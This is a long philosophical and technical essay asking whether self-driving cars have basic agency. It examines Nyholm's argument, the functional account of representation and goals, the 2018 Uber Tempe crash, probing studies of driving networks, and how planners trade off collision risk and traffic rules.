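# Are Self-Driving Cars Agents? Goals, Representations and Responsibility

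## The question, and the simplest kind of agent

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers have long argued over whether infants, animals, companies and states are also agents, and more recently over whether machines are. Self-driving cars have become a favourite test case, partly because they are already on the roads and sometimes hurt people. Some writers fear that if the car itself acted, there may be no human who can fairly be held responsible for what it did.

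A driverless taxi is carrying a passenger along a city street at 25 miles an hour. Ahead, a man walks up to the kerb and stops, half turned towards the road. The taxi slows almost to walking pace and moves a little away from him. He stays where he is, and the taxi picks up speed again. If a human had been driving, we would readily say that the driver slowed down for the man. If the taxi had slowed because a tyre was losing air, we would say that the slowing happened to the car and was not something the car did. Was the slowing at the kerb something the taxi did, or something that happened to it?

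In the very broad sense in which salt acts on ice and a leaking tyre acts on a car, agency is almost everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out. The dispute about self-driving cars concerns a narrower sense, in which some of what goes on in a thing is its own doing. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argued that a self-driving car is an agent in one such sense. He starts from the simplest form of agency, which he calls basic, and then credits the car with more advanced forms that build on it. His argument that the car has basic agency takes only a few lines and relies mostly on an account of agency that Christian List and Philip Pettit had developed while thinking about companies and governments.

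### Which cars are in question

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to what the system does while it is switched on. At level 0 a human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At level 2 it does both, but the human must keep watching the road and remains the driver. Levels 1 and 2 are called driver assistance. Self-driving begins at level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the human may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car, such as the taxi at the kerb, drives itself within limits of place, road type and weather, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, so it needs no human in reserve. A level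 5 car would drive itself without those limits.

Such taxis are no longer experimental. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six cities and had several well-funded competitors. By early March it was in ten markets. TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin, and four new ones, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, where the first riders came by invitation. Later that month the company announced 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. It had first passed 250,000 the previous April. Its cars now also run in Nashville, and in late September Waymo (2026) reported a total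 of 270 million autonomous miles. The ride and mileage figures are the company's own.

### The standard theory of action

The most widely held account of what makes an event a human action grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s and is known as the standard theory, or the causal theory, of action. It holds that an event is an intentional action if the agent's own mental states cause it in the right way and make it sensible from the agent's point of view. In the simplest version, these states are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Many later versions add intentions as a separate kind of state that guides longer plans. A human driver who slows at the kerb wants to avoid hitting the man, believes that he may step out, and brakes because of that desire and belief.

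The theory also covers things people do without meaning to. If someone switches on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting him is still something she did, because her act was intentional under the description "switching on the light".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most serious and persistent difficulty for the theory is deviant causal chains, in which a mental state causes the intended result but not "in the right way". In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. The right mental state caused the right movement, but he did not act. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew means to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian,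 who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew does act, since he is driving, but the killing matches his plan only by coincidence.

A deviant case could arise with a driverless taxi too. Suppose detecting the man overloads a processor, which trips a fault that cuts power to the motor. The taxi would then slow because it had detected him, but it would not have slowed *for* him. So even a defender of the car's agency has to say that information about the man guided the slowing, not just that it played some part in it.

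The standard theory may not apply to the taxi. It explains action by beliefs, desires and intentions, and most of its defenders think these states can explain a system's behaviour only if the system really has them inside it, with the right content. It is far from obvious whether artificial systems do. Davidson himself held that only creatures with language have such states, which would exclude dogs as well as the taxi. On a more modest reading, however, the theory may describe only one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and leave room for more basic kinds that require less of the agent. Nyholm's claim about cars concerns these more basic kinds.

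### Pettit's robot

On the thinner account, as on the standard theory, an agent has states that register how things are and states that set how they are to be, and the two together produce behaviour. But the thinner account doesn't require these states to be made of anything in particular or to feel a certain way from within. Philosophers call it a functional account because it identifies a state by what the state does. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs and desires along these lines, with no mention of language or a brain. A belief represents how things stand, and a desire represents a condition to be brought about or ranks several such conditions against each other.

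Pettit's illustration is a robot that does one household chore. In Nyholm's retelling, the robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. When it finds one, it deals with it in a set way, such as putting it in a bucket. Otherwise it keeps moving until it finds one. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a similar robot in more detail. Its task is to stand things upright on a flat surface such as a table top, and its receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles there. If a bottle is lying on its side, the robot has to wheel over to it, grasp it and lever it up, whatever the bottle's size, shape or distance.

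This machine has representations because it could not do the job without them. The robot must change internally in response to each new scene, and the changed state must then guide its movements as they unfold. That state can also be wrong. Pettit remarks that certain lighting may mislead the robot about where an object is, so that it reaches for the wrong spot. He distinguishes this from a failure of action, in which the robot correctly registers a bottle near the edge of the table but knocks it to the floor while trying to lift it. An observer who can tell these two faults apart has some reason to treat registering and acting as separate parts of the machine.

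A similar argument supports calling the full bucket, or the upright bottle, a goal. Many things reliably end up in some condition without having it as a goal. A sunflower ends up facing the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent, since the only variation it copes with is in the sun's angle. The robot's behaviour depends on whether the condition already holds. It moves when a bottle has fallen but not when the bottle is upright, and its movements differ from one fallen bottle to the next while the result stays the same. In the bucket version, the robot keeps searching even when the room is empty. How much variation a system must handle to count as an agent is a matter of degree, and Pettit sets further conditions on how robustly it must pursue its goal, which bear on the line between agents and mere mechanisms.

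In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit had turned the example into a general account. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, who applies it to artificial systems, sets out its three conditions. An agent has:

- representational states, which register how things are in its environment;
- motivational states, which specify how things there should be;
- a capacity to process these states and act on them, so as to close the gap between how things are and how they should be.

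Pauer-Studer (2016), in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, reads each condition as necessary and the three together as sufficient. An example of Laukyte's shows what the last condition adds. A thermostat registers 15 degrees, is set to 25, and responds by bringing the room to 10, although it is not broken and its job is to reach the set temperature. It has a state for how things are and a state for how they should be, but its behaviour makes no sense given either. A car with a perfect map of the street and a destination in memory would fail in the same way if neither affected its steering.

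### Nyholm's argument

Nyholm came to the question through two accidents in 2016. In February, a Google test car drove into a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm observed that writers on the ethics of such crashes often describe automated cars as making decisions, sometimes life-and-death ones, without asking what kind of agency they are attributing to the cars. He proposed asking first which functions the cars can perform. He does not object in principle to the older approach, which asks under what descriptions a movement is intentional or what reasons lay behind it, but he thinks functions are a better starting point for robots.

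His argument for the simplest kind of agency, laid out in steps, runs as follows:

1. A system that pursues goals on the basis of representations, within some limited domain, has basic agency in that domain.
2. A self-driving car pursues a goal in traffic, namely getting to its destination.
3. It does so in a way that is sensitive to representations of its surroundings, which its sensors and its internal model of those surroundings generate.
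4. So a self-driving car has basic agency in the domain of driving.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement has to be with one of them. Premise 1 comes from Pettit's robot and works as a definition. It is limited to a domain, so the car only has to be good at driving, just as the robot may be helpless outside its room. Premise 2 does not require the car to have chosen where to go. Nyholm grants that the passenger picks the destination, and he emphasizes this later, when he asks whether the car acts alone. For basic agency, a goal set by someone else is enough. One can still question whether the destination is the car's goal at all, or only a fact about what the passenger wants from it. Nyholm gives Premise 3 a single sentence and offers no theory of representation. Whether the data structures inside a driving system count as representations is as much an engineering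 question as a philosophical one.

The argument fits one of the two accidents better than the other. Premise 2 refers to a destination, so it describes a level 4 taxi much better than it describes the Tesla. The Tesla had a driver assistance system, which kept the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while a human chose the route and was supposed to watch the road.

Even for the taxi, the argument only partly explains the case of the man at the kerb. It explains how that case differs from the leaking tyre, since only at the kerb is the car's speed governed by a state that registers a person near the lane and could have been mistaken. But slowing down delays the passenger, so to make sense of it as something the car did, one has to credit the car with another goal, such as avoiding collisions, or with a rule about how it may pursue the goal it has. Nyholm takes the second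 option and treats following traffic rules as the mark of a more advanced kind of agency, which he also grants to the car.

Some philosophers would reject premise 1. Pauer-Studer accepts that the functional account explains how a robot moves, but denies that the robot is an agent "in the full sense". She holds that an agent must be able to ask whether it has good reason to act on a desire, and a robot merely responds to its program. So far the disagreement is largely about how broadly to use the word "agent", since Nyholm too denies that the car can discuss the reasons for and against what it does, and so denies that it has what he calls responsible agency. But Pauer-Studer adds that people can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot only as a metaphor. This is a more serious objection, because if the car's goals and representations are equally metaphorical, premises 2 and 3 are false as they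 stand, and using a different word for "agent" in the conclusion would not save the argument.

Barandiaran and colleagues set different conditions for the simplest agent in a 2009 proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. They don't require representations, but they do require the agent to keep itself in existence through its own metabolism while it regulates its interactions with its surroundings. Bacteria meet these conditions, but no existing artificial system does. A car is far from meeting them, since it neither grows nor repairs itself out of what it takes in. This account captures what is special about living things, whereas List and Pettit's describes what a company, a person and a tidying robot might have in common and is more useful for asking how to explain and predict what a car does in traffic.

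### What does not follow from basic agency

People who resist calling a car an agent often have a more demanding idea of agency in mind than the one Pettit's robot illustrates. The most likely source of confusion is the word "autonomous", which engineers use to mean that no human is driving, while philosophers usually mean that someone governs herself by ends she has adopted or could reject. The taxi can have basic agency even though it does not set its own travel goals, and its designers and lawmakers decide how cautious and law-abiding it should be. List treats intentional agency as one of three conditions for free will, along with having alternative possibilities to choose from and causal control over the resulting actions. He thinks that some AI systems may well satisfy all three, but he has to argue for each separately.

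The three conditions do not include consciousness either. Laukyte notes that companies and artificial agents both lack a conscious mind like a human's, but that people can still judge their actions as rational or irrational. If List and Pettit are right that a company can be an agent, then agency cannot require conscious experience. The argument for the car's basic agency therefore does not depend on whether machines have experiences, and it is not evidence that they do.

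Moral agency, which makes someone fairly open to praise or blame, requires much more. List and Pettit require, among other things, that the agent face a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, and that it be able to understand the choice in those terms. The taxi at the kerb plausibly meets the first requirement, since a man's safety depends on its speed, but it can slow down without meeting the second.

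Moral status is different again, because it concerns what others owe to a being, whatever that being can do. An infant has moral status long before anyone can fairly blame it for anything. Laukyte, who is unusually willing to consider rights for machines, remarks that nobody would give rights to a thermostat merely because it behaves rationally. She argues for recognising artificial agents on the model of companies' legal rights, but only if they also interact with other agents and qualify for responsibility and personhood.

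## How a self-driving car represents its surroundings

Nyholm's third premise is that a self-driving car heads for its destination in a way that is sensitive to representations of its surroundings. This is easiest to check in a modular system, where engineers build separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, and investigators can read the result that each stage passes to the next. In March 2018, an Uber test car with such a system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published an unusually detailed description of the car's software in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and a technical companion, the *Vehicle Automation Report*. The system is long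 out of date, but it shows the usual order of the stages.

### From sensors to predicted paths

The Uber car had three main kinds of sensor. A lidar unit on the roof measured the distance to objects in every direction, out to more than 100 metres, by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, out to 180 metres. Eleven cameras detected things that lidar and radar could not, such as the colour of a traffic light.

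The software had to pick out separate objects from these data and classify each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle, or "other" if it could not identify the object. A single lidar scan gives an object's position but not its velocity, which the software can work out by tracking the object across scans. If it detects an object near the kerb, then detects one 15 centimetres further left a tenth of a second later, and treats the two as the same object, it can calculate that the object is moving left at 1.5 metres per second, a walking pace.

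The car also carried a detailed map, which Uber's staff had made by driving the route manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs and buildings. During a test, the software located the car by matching sensor readings against this map. It used satellite positioning only when someone switched the system on.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a "goal", the engineers' word for where objects of that class usually head. A vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along it. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could project their observed movement forward as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or course. A taxi built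 this way would slow for the man at the kerb only if one of his predicted paths entered its lane.

### An estimate that rises and falls

Detectors sometimes miss people and sometimes fire at nothing, so a driving system needs some way of weighing one reading against another. The standard way is Bayes' theorem. Suppose the taxi's software keeps an estimate of the probability that a person is in the lane ahead, and that it starts at 0.10. If someone is there, the detector fires 90% of the time. If the lane is empty, it still fires 5% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) After one detection the estimate becomes:

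(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

The estimate is only 0.67 because the software initially treated an empty lane as nine times as likely as an occupied one, so a third of all detections would be false alarms. The next calculation starts from 0.67 instead of 0.10. A second detection raises the estimate to 0.97. If the detector finds nothing instead, the estimate drops to 0.17, and another reading with no detection would lower it to about 0.02.

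Suppose the planner slows the taxi whenever the estimate is above 0.5. The taxi slows after the first detection and speeds up again after the miss. A real planner would slow down at a much lower estimate, since hitting someone is far worse than slowing down unnecessarily. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which they often aren't. A reflection in a shop window may cause a false detection in every scan, and then an estimate of 0.97 is far too high.

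### Why the estimate counts as a representation

Many things in a car correlate with people in the road without representing them. Brake discs run hotter in a crowded town centre than on an empty road, so their temperature roughly indicates how busy the street is, but the driving software doesn't use it to find people. The estimate of 0.67 also carries information about the lane, but the planner uses it to set the taxi's speed.

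Another difference is that the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a cardboard figure outside a shop sets off the detector. If the detector's state stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "person or cardboard figure" and would be correct in both cases. We can call the reading a mistake only if we can say what the state is for. In a modular system, the engineers settle this when they build the detector to find people and connect its output to the planner. If the detector is a trained network, training also helps settle it, since the network has its settings partly because they matched people in recorded scenes. Philosophers who explain what a state represents by its function give a similar account of animals, with natural selection in place of the engineers.

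In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski distinguish a representation's vehicle, target and content. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the information, the target is what the representation is about, and the content is the set of conditions under which it is accurate. In the example, the vehicle is a number in the computer's memory and the target is a stretch of lane. A classification such as "bicycle" can be false, while a probability such as 0.67 isn't simply true or false but can be badly calibrated.

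Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that representations are real because they help explain failure. Suppose a dog searches the garden for a bone that its owner has already taken away. The dog fails because it is wrong about where the bone is, not because it is irrational. They do not think that every successful response to the world needs a representation, since a bacterium may swim towards food without one. They find the case much stronger for systems that learn from their mistakes, or that check a model against several sources of feedback. A driving system's settings normally stay fixed during a trip, so it is a doubtful example of learning, but it does check lidar, radar and cameras against one another and against the map.

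A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the content is only the engineers' interpretation. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, and the word "pedestrian" in the car's memory seems to get its meaning the same way. If the engineers renamed the class "7", the car would drive exactly as before. On this view, electrical states cause other electrical states and eventually braking, and any meaning exists only in the engineers' minds.

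Similar doubts arise in the study of brains. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a collection of papers on representation, Sprevak and Fallon describe an argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that much of what neuroscientists explain by neural representations could be explained just as well by "causal mediators", states that pass an effect along without being about anything. They want stronger evidence for representations, including evidence of how later computations use the state. In the same collection, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science, partly over whether the state can misrepresent.

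Renaming the class shows that the label is conventional, but it doesn't change the state's links to the sensors and the planner, which determine the mistakes the car will make. Engineers can even be wrong about what their own system represents. If they find that a trained "pedestrian" class responds to anything tall and narrow, including bollards, they have learned something about the state that they couldn't have discovered if it meant whatever they took it to mean. Krakauer and Ramsey's demand is also easier to meet in a modular car than in a brain, because an engineer can trace exactly what the prediction stage does with each class.

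The sceptic's remaining point is that human purposes determine what the detector is for. This matters to anyone looking for representations that do not depend on an outside interpreter. Nyholm's premise does not require such representations, just as his premise about goals does not require the car to have chosen its own destination.

### What the Uber car registered at Tempe

The crash happened at 9:58 on a dry evening, on a road with street lighting. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles an hour. The woman was walking from the central reservation towards the right-hand side of the road, and there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed from the car's own records how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

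| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
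| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The changes of class caused the bad predictions, because whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's tracking history to predict its path. Each time, it treated the woman as a new object with one known position and no known movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal for the class and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. The software in the Bayesian example would have a similar problem if it went back to 0.10 every time the detector changed its label, because evidence from successive readings could not accumulate.

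A steadier classification would not necessarily have saved her. When the software classified her as a bicycle, it still assigned her the goal of moving along the lane. To predict from her movement that she would cross, it would have had to classify her consistently as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as a pedestrian at all. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking, but 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

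At that point the software registered an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the human operator took control. The hardest braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision, either when the delay began or when it ended. The design did not use hard braking merely to make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

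The Tempe crash is a case of misrepresentation because the car detected the pedestrian but was wrong about how she was moving. Its radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor faults. The planner did not malfunction either, since a car has no reason to brake for something that will stay in the next lane. The car kept its speed because it represented her as standing still or moving along the left lane, and she was doing neither. In the last 1.2 seconds, the software correctly placed her in the car's path, and the fault lay in the design, which withheld the brakes. Pettit's tidying robot could also misrepresent an object, or be prevented by its design from acting on a correct representation.

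Uber's later changes to the software made sense as repairs because they brought the car's internal states closer to what people on foot actually do. An object now kept its history when its class changed, and crossing away from a crosswalk became a possible goal for a pedestrian. A sceptic could accurately describe the whole sequence as laser pulses, class codes and a missing brake command, but that description would not explain why the changes were repairs. Uber then re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, and reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking in time to avoid her. This was the company's own test, and the new version included other changes, so it does not show how much the better tracking contributed.

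Nick Shea argues, in Sprevak and Fallon's summary, that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense and that the agent needs a mechanism to keep them coherent. In the crash, the Uber software treated one woman as a series of unrelated objects for about four seconds. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, so it seems more plausible that coherence broke down in a situation the designers had not provided for than that the car was never an agent.

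### Networks without labelled parts

In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into a driving path, and no variable in it is labeled "bicycle". To look for representations in such a network, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some fact about the road from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also alter the internal activity and see whether the planned path changes.

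In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a network that plans from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. They broke its internal activity into features and found groups of features that matched left turns, right turns, and slow and fast driving straight ahead. From these groups they recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. These results are weak evidence about how the network represents the car's surroundings, because it receives the instruction and the car's motion as inputs.

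Their other tests are more informative. When they edited only the picture, changing a traffic light or adding a stop sign, particular features responded. Turning individual features up or down bent the planned path or changed the braking in a predictable way. The picture accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features directly, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. Those shares depend on how much the researchers varied the route and motion, but they suggest that the network relies heavily on inputs other than the picture.

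*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a driving network's internal states can be wrong about other vehicles. The researchers studied networks trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, which received the positions of nearby vehicles as data rather than images. They tested whether the networks encoded where those vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Probes predicted these positions better from the networks' internal activity than from the raw inputs, mainly in easy cases such as driving straight. In simulated near-collisions, the networks often registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers replaced a wrong internal prediction with the correct one, the plan they decoded from the network shifted towards a safer path. These states meet the definition of a representation because they carry information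 about other vehicles, can be wrong about them and affect the plan.

A network can also contain information that does not guide it well. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a separate monitor that reads early signs of failure from a driving network's internal states without changing the network. If the network still fails, the monitor could read those signs, but they did not change the driving enough to prevent the failure.

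### Does competence require a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning approximate probabilities for what happens next, given the present situation and an action. Having such a model is different from registering that a man is at the kerb now, so the proof does not make probing unnecessary.

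The proof works rather like offering someone a series of bets. Give the agent a choice between two goals: pass the kerb many times and have someone step out on at most k occasions, or have it happen on more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is likelier to succeed. Raise k step by step, and the point at which the agent switches reveals the probability implicit in its choices. If P is the true probability, n the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence, and δ the agent's maximum shortfall from the best possible success rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

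√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.1 and an agent with a shortfall of 10%, the error may be as large as 0.14 if the agent can handle sequences of 11 subgoals, which makes the guarantee useless. With 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.045. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit with 101 subgoals is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. The guarantee is weak for rare events, such as a child running out between parked cars, which matter a great deal in driving. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model.

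The theorem's assumptions fit a self-driving car badly. The theorem requires an environment whose probabilities never change and in which every state can be reached from every other, but traffic patterns change and a fatal crash cannot be undone. It also requires the agent to be competent at goals much stranger than reaching an address. Finally, it assumes that the agent observes everything, but objects such as parked vans block part of a car's view. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that last assumption and allows the agent to act partly at random. But the proof gives the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if delay were penalized, as it would be for a taxi whose passengers care how long the trip takes.

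Richens and colleagues point out that, even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also criticise an older result, the good regulator theorem, which Bielecka and Miłkowski cite as showing that every optimal controller has a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues read it as showing only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way.

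To find out whether an end-to-end taxi represents its surroundings, engineers have to test its particular network. They could look for an internal state that changes when a man appears at the kerb, alter that state, and see whether the taxi still slows down.

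## How a self-driving car pursues a goal

Nyholm's second premise, that a self-driving car pursues a goal, rests on what the car does between receiving a passenger's address and arriving there. A self-driving taxi has to turn the address into thousands of small changes of steering and speed, most of which depend on things nobody could have known at the start, such as a man stopping at a kerb. In a modular system, the planning and control stages produce these changes.

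### From an address to a turn of the wheel

Engineers usually divide the driving task into layers. The top layer treats the map as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, gives each stretch an expected travel time, and searches for the route with the shortest total time. The next layer picks a manoeuvre for the coming seconds, such as staying in lane, changing lanes, giving way or stopping. A path planner then calculates the car's position and speed at each moment of that manoeuvre. The control layer turns this path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes, and corrects them if something such as a side wind pushes the car off course. The boundaries between layers vary between companies, and some planners choose the manoeuvre and the path together.

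In a common design, the path planner generates many candidate paths, gives each a score called its cost, and picks the path with the lowest cost. The formula for the score, called the cost function, typically adds up things the designers want to keep low, such as delay, harsh braking and collision risk, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much it matters.

The car then drives only the beginning of the chosen path. If the planner computes an eight-second path ten times a second, the car follows about 1% of each path before a new one, based on newer sensor data, replaces it. So if the man at the kerb turns and walks away, one of the next few plans won't include slowing down for him, and the car doesn't need a separate step to cancel the old plan.

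### The same goal under different estimates

Suppose the taxi's planner has only three candidates: keep its speed, slow down, or stop and wait. As in the Bayesian example, p is the software's estimate of the probability that a person is in the lane ahead. All the numbers are again invented. The cost function is:

cost = seconds of delay + 1000 × chance of a collision

If someone is there, keeping speed has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in a collision, since the person will usually step back or the car will brake in time under a later plan. Slowing cuts the chance to 1 in 100 but adds 3 seconds to the trip. Stopping eliminates it but adds 10 seconds. If p is the probability that someone is there and a collision counts as 1,000 seconds of delay, the expected penalties are 100p for keeping speed, 3 + 10p for slowing, and 10 for stopping.

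| p | Keep speed | Slow | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 3.2 | 10 | keep speed |
| 0.10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | slow |
| 0.67 | 67 | 9.7 | 10 | slow |
| 0.97 | 97 | 12.7 | 10 | stop |

The taxi keeps its speed while p is below about 0.03, slows between 0.03 and 0.7, and stops above 0.7. The cost function is the same in every row, so the differences in behaviour come entirely from the estimate p. Nyholm's definition requires this structure, in which a system pursues a goal in a way that is sensitive to representations.

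The goal can also vary while the estimate stays fixed. If the engineers cut the weight from 1000 to 100, the taxi keeps its speed until p reaches one third, and it never stops, even when p is 1. With the same estimate of 0.10, a taxi with the old weight and a taxi with the new one would treat the man differently. Predicting what either taxi will do requires knowing both its estimate and its weights, which is a good reason to count them as separate parts of the explanation.

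A weight of 1000 is far too low for a real car, because it makes a collision only as bad as a 17-minute delay. At p = 0.02, the taxi in the example accepts a 1 in 500 chance of hitting someone to save three seconds. Raising the weight would reduce the chance it accepts but wouldn't remove the trade-off, because a car that accepted no chance of a collision could never move in traffic.

### Arriving, and not hitting anyone

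The taxi's goal of reaching the address ends when it arrives, but it has to avoid collisions throughout the trip. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) calls the first kind of goal transient and the second invariant, and argues that a car must pursue both together. If the taxi only had to avoid collisions, it could do so by never leaving its depot.

If a goal is a condition that prompts the system to act when it isn't met, arriving is a simple case, because the taxi keeps driving until it reaches the address. Avoiding collisions is less simple. A thermostat can wait for the room to get cold, since it can warm the room up again, but a taxi that waited for a collision would act too late. It has to act on a prediction that it will collide, which requires more of its representations. The taxi needs to estimate where the man at the kerb will be in two seconds,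 whereas reaching the address mostly requires it to track its own position.

The driver assistance system of the Tesla in the fatal crash of 2016 had no destination, but it did have conditions to maintain, such as staying in its lane. If such invariant conditions count as goals, the Tesla could also have had basic agency, though in a much narrower domain than a taxi's. Sifakis similarly holds that a system is more autonomous the richer the set of goals it can pursue, and he gives simple lane-keeping as an example of limited autonomy.

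### Traffic rules as constraints or as costs

Sifakis writes that a car must never collide with anything. The cost function above is less strict, since it penalizes the risk of collision but lets the planner accept some risk in exchange for other benefits. Engineers face the same choice with traffic rules. They can write a rule as a hard constraint, so that the planner discards every candidate path that breaks it before comparing costs, or as a term in the cost function, so that breaking the rule raises a path's cost but doesn't rule it out.

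Suppose a delivery van blocks the taxi's lane, and the only way round crosses a solid white line. If the rule against crossing is a hard constraint, the taxi waits until the van leaves, even if that takes an hour. Suppose instead that crossing the line carries a penalty of 30 points, and waiting carries one point per second, as before. The taxi then waits if it expects the van to leave within 30 seconds, and otherwise goes round as long as the other lane is clear. A taxi designed this way gets more people to work, but it breaks a rule whenever it calculates that doing so carries a lower penalty.

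In practice, hard constraints and penalties differ less than they seem to. A penalty of a million works like a hard constraint in almost any situation. A planner with only hard constraints needs a fallback for when every available path breaks one, such as when someone steps into the road and the taxi can avoid them only by crossing the line. Designers can rank the rules so that the planner breaks the least important one first.

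Nyholm treats being constrained by rules as the mark of principled agency. A hard constraint fits this description well because it limits how the car may pursue its goal. A rule written as a small penalty looks more like another quantity the car tries to minimize, alongside delay. But it would be odd if a car became a different kind of agent when an engineer changed a penalty from 30 to a million. It seems better to ask what the car does when the rule conflicts with something else.

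However engineers write a rule, the car can follow it only if its software registers that the rule applies. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision. Before the collision, one of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that an officer is directing traffic even when a lorry passes between them.

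### Where the goal is

A critic who accepts all of this might still ask which part of the taxi is the goal. One candidate is the stored coordinates of the destination, since changing them sends the taxi somewhere else. But the coordinates do nothing unless the planner uses them, and they have no bearing on whether the taxi hits anyone along the way. Another candidate is the cost function, which covers avoiding collisions as well as reaching the destination. A third is the taxi's whole pattern of behaviour, which includes reaching the address by whatever streets are open and slowing for anyone in the way.

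Most philosophers who write about representation discuss states that register how things are. In *Directive Representation and the Job Description Challenge*, a recent paper in the philosophy of neuroscience, Ward (2026) asks when directive states, which shape what a system does, deserve to be called representations. Motor commands in the brain are an example. The challenge in her title comes from William Ramsey, who asked what job a state must do in a system to count as a representation. Ward answers that directive representations help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome even though conditions inside or outside it vary. The state must make a specific causal contribution to that outcome, and the contribution must be "decouplable" from any particular behaviour of the system. She thinks that scientists attribute content to directive states far too freely.

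The destination entry meets this test well. It makes a specific difference to where the taxi ends up, and it isn't tied to any particular turn, since the same entry can lead to a left turn one day and a detour the next. A command to brake with a certain force meets the test poorly because it is tied to just one behaviour. The planned path falls in between. The control layer adjusts the steering to keep the car on the path in wind and rain, but a new path replaces it after only a tenth of a second.

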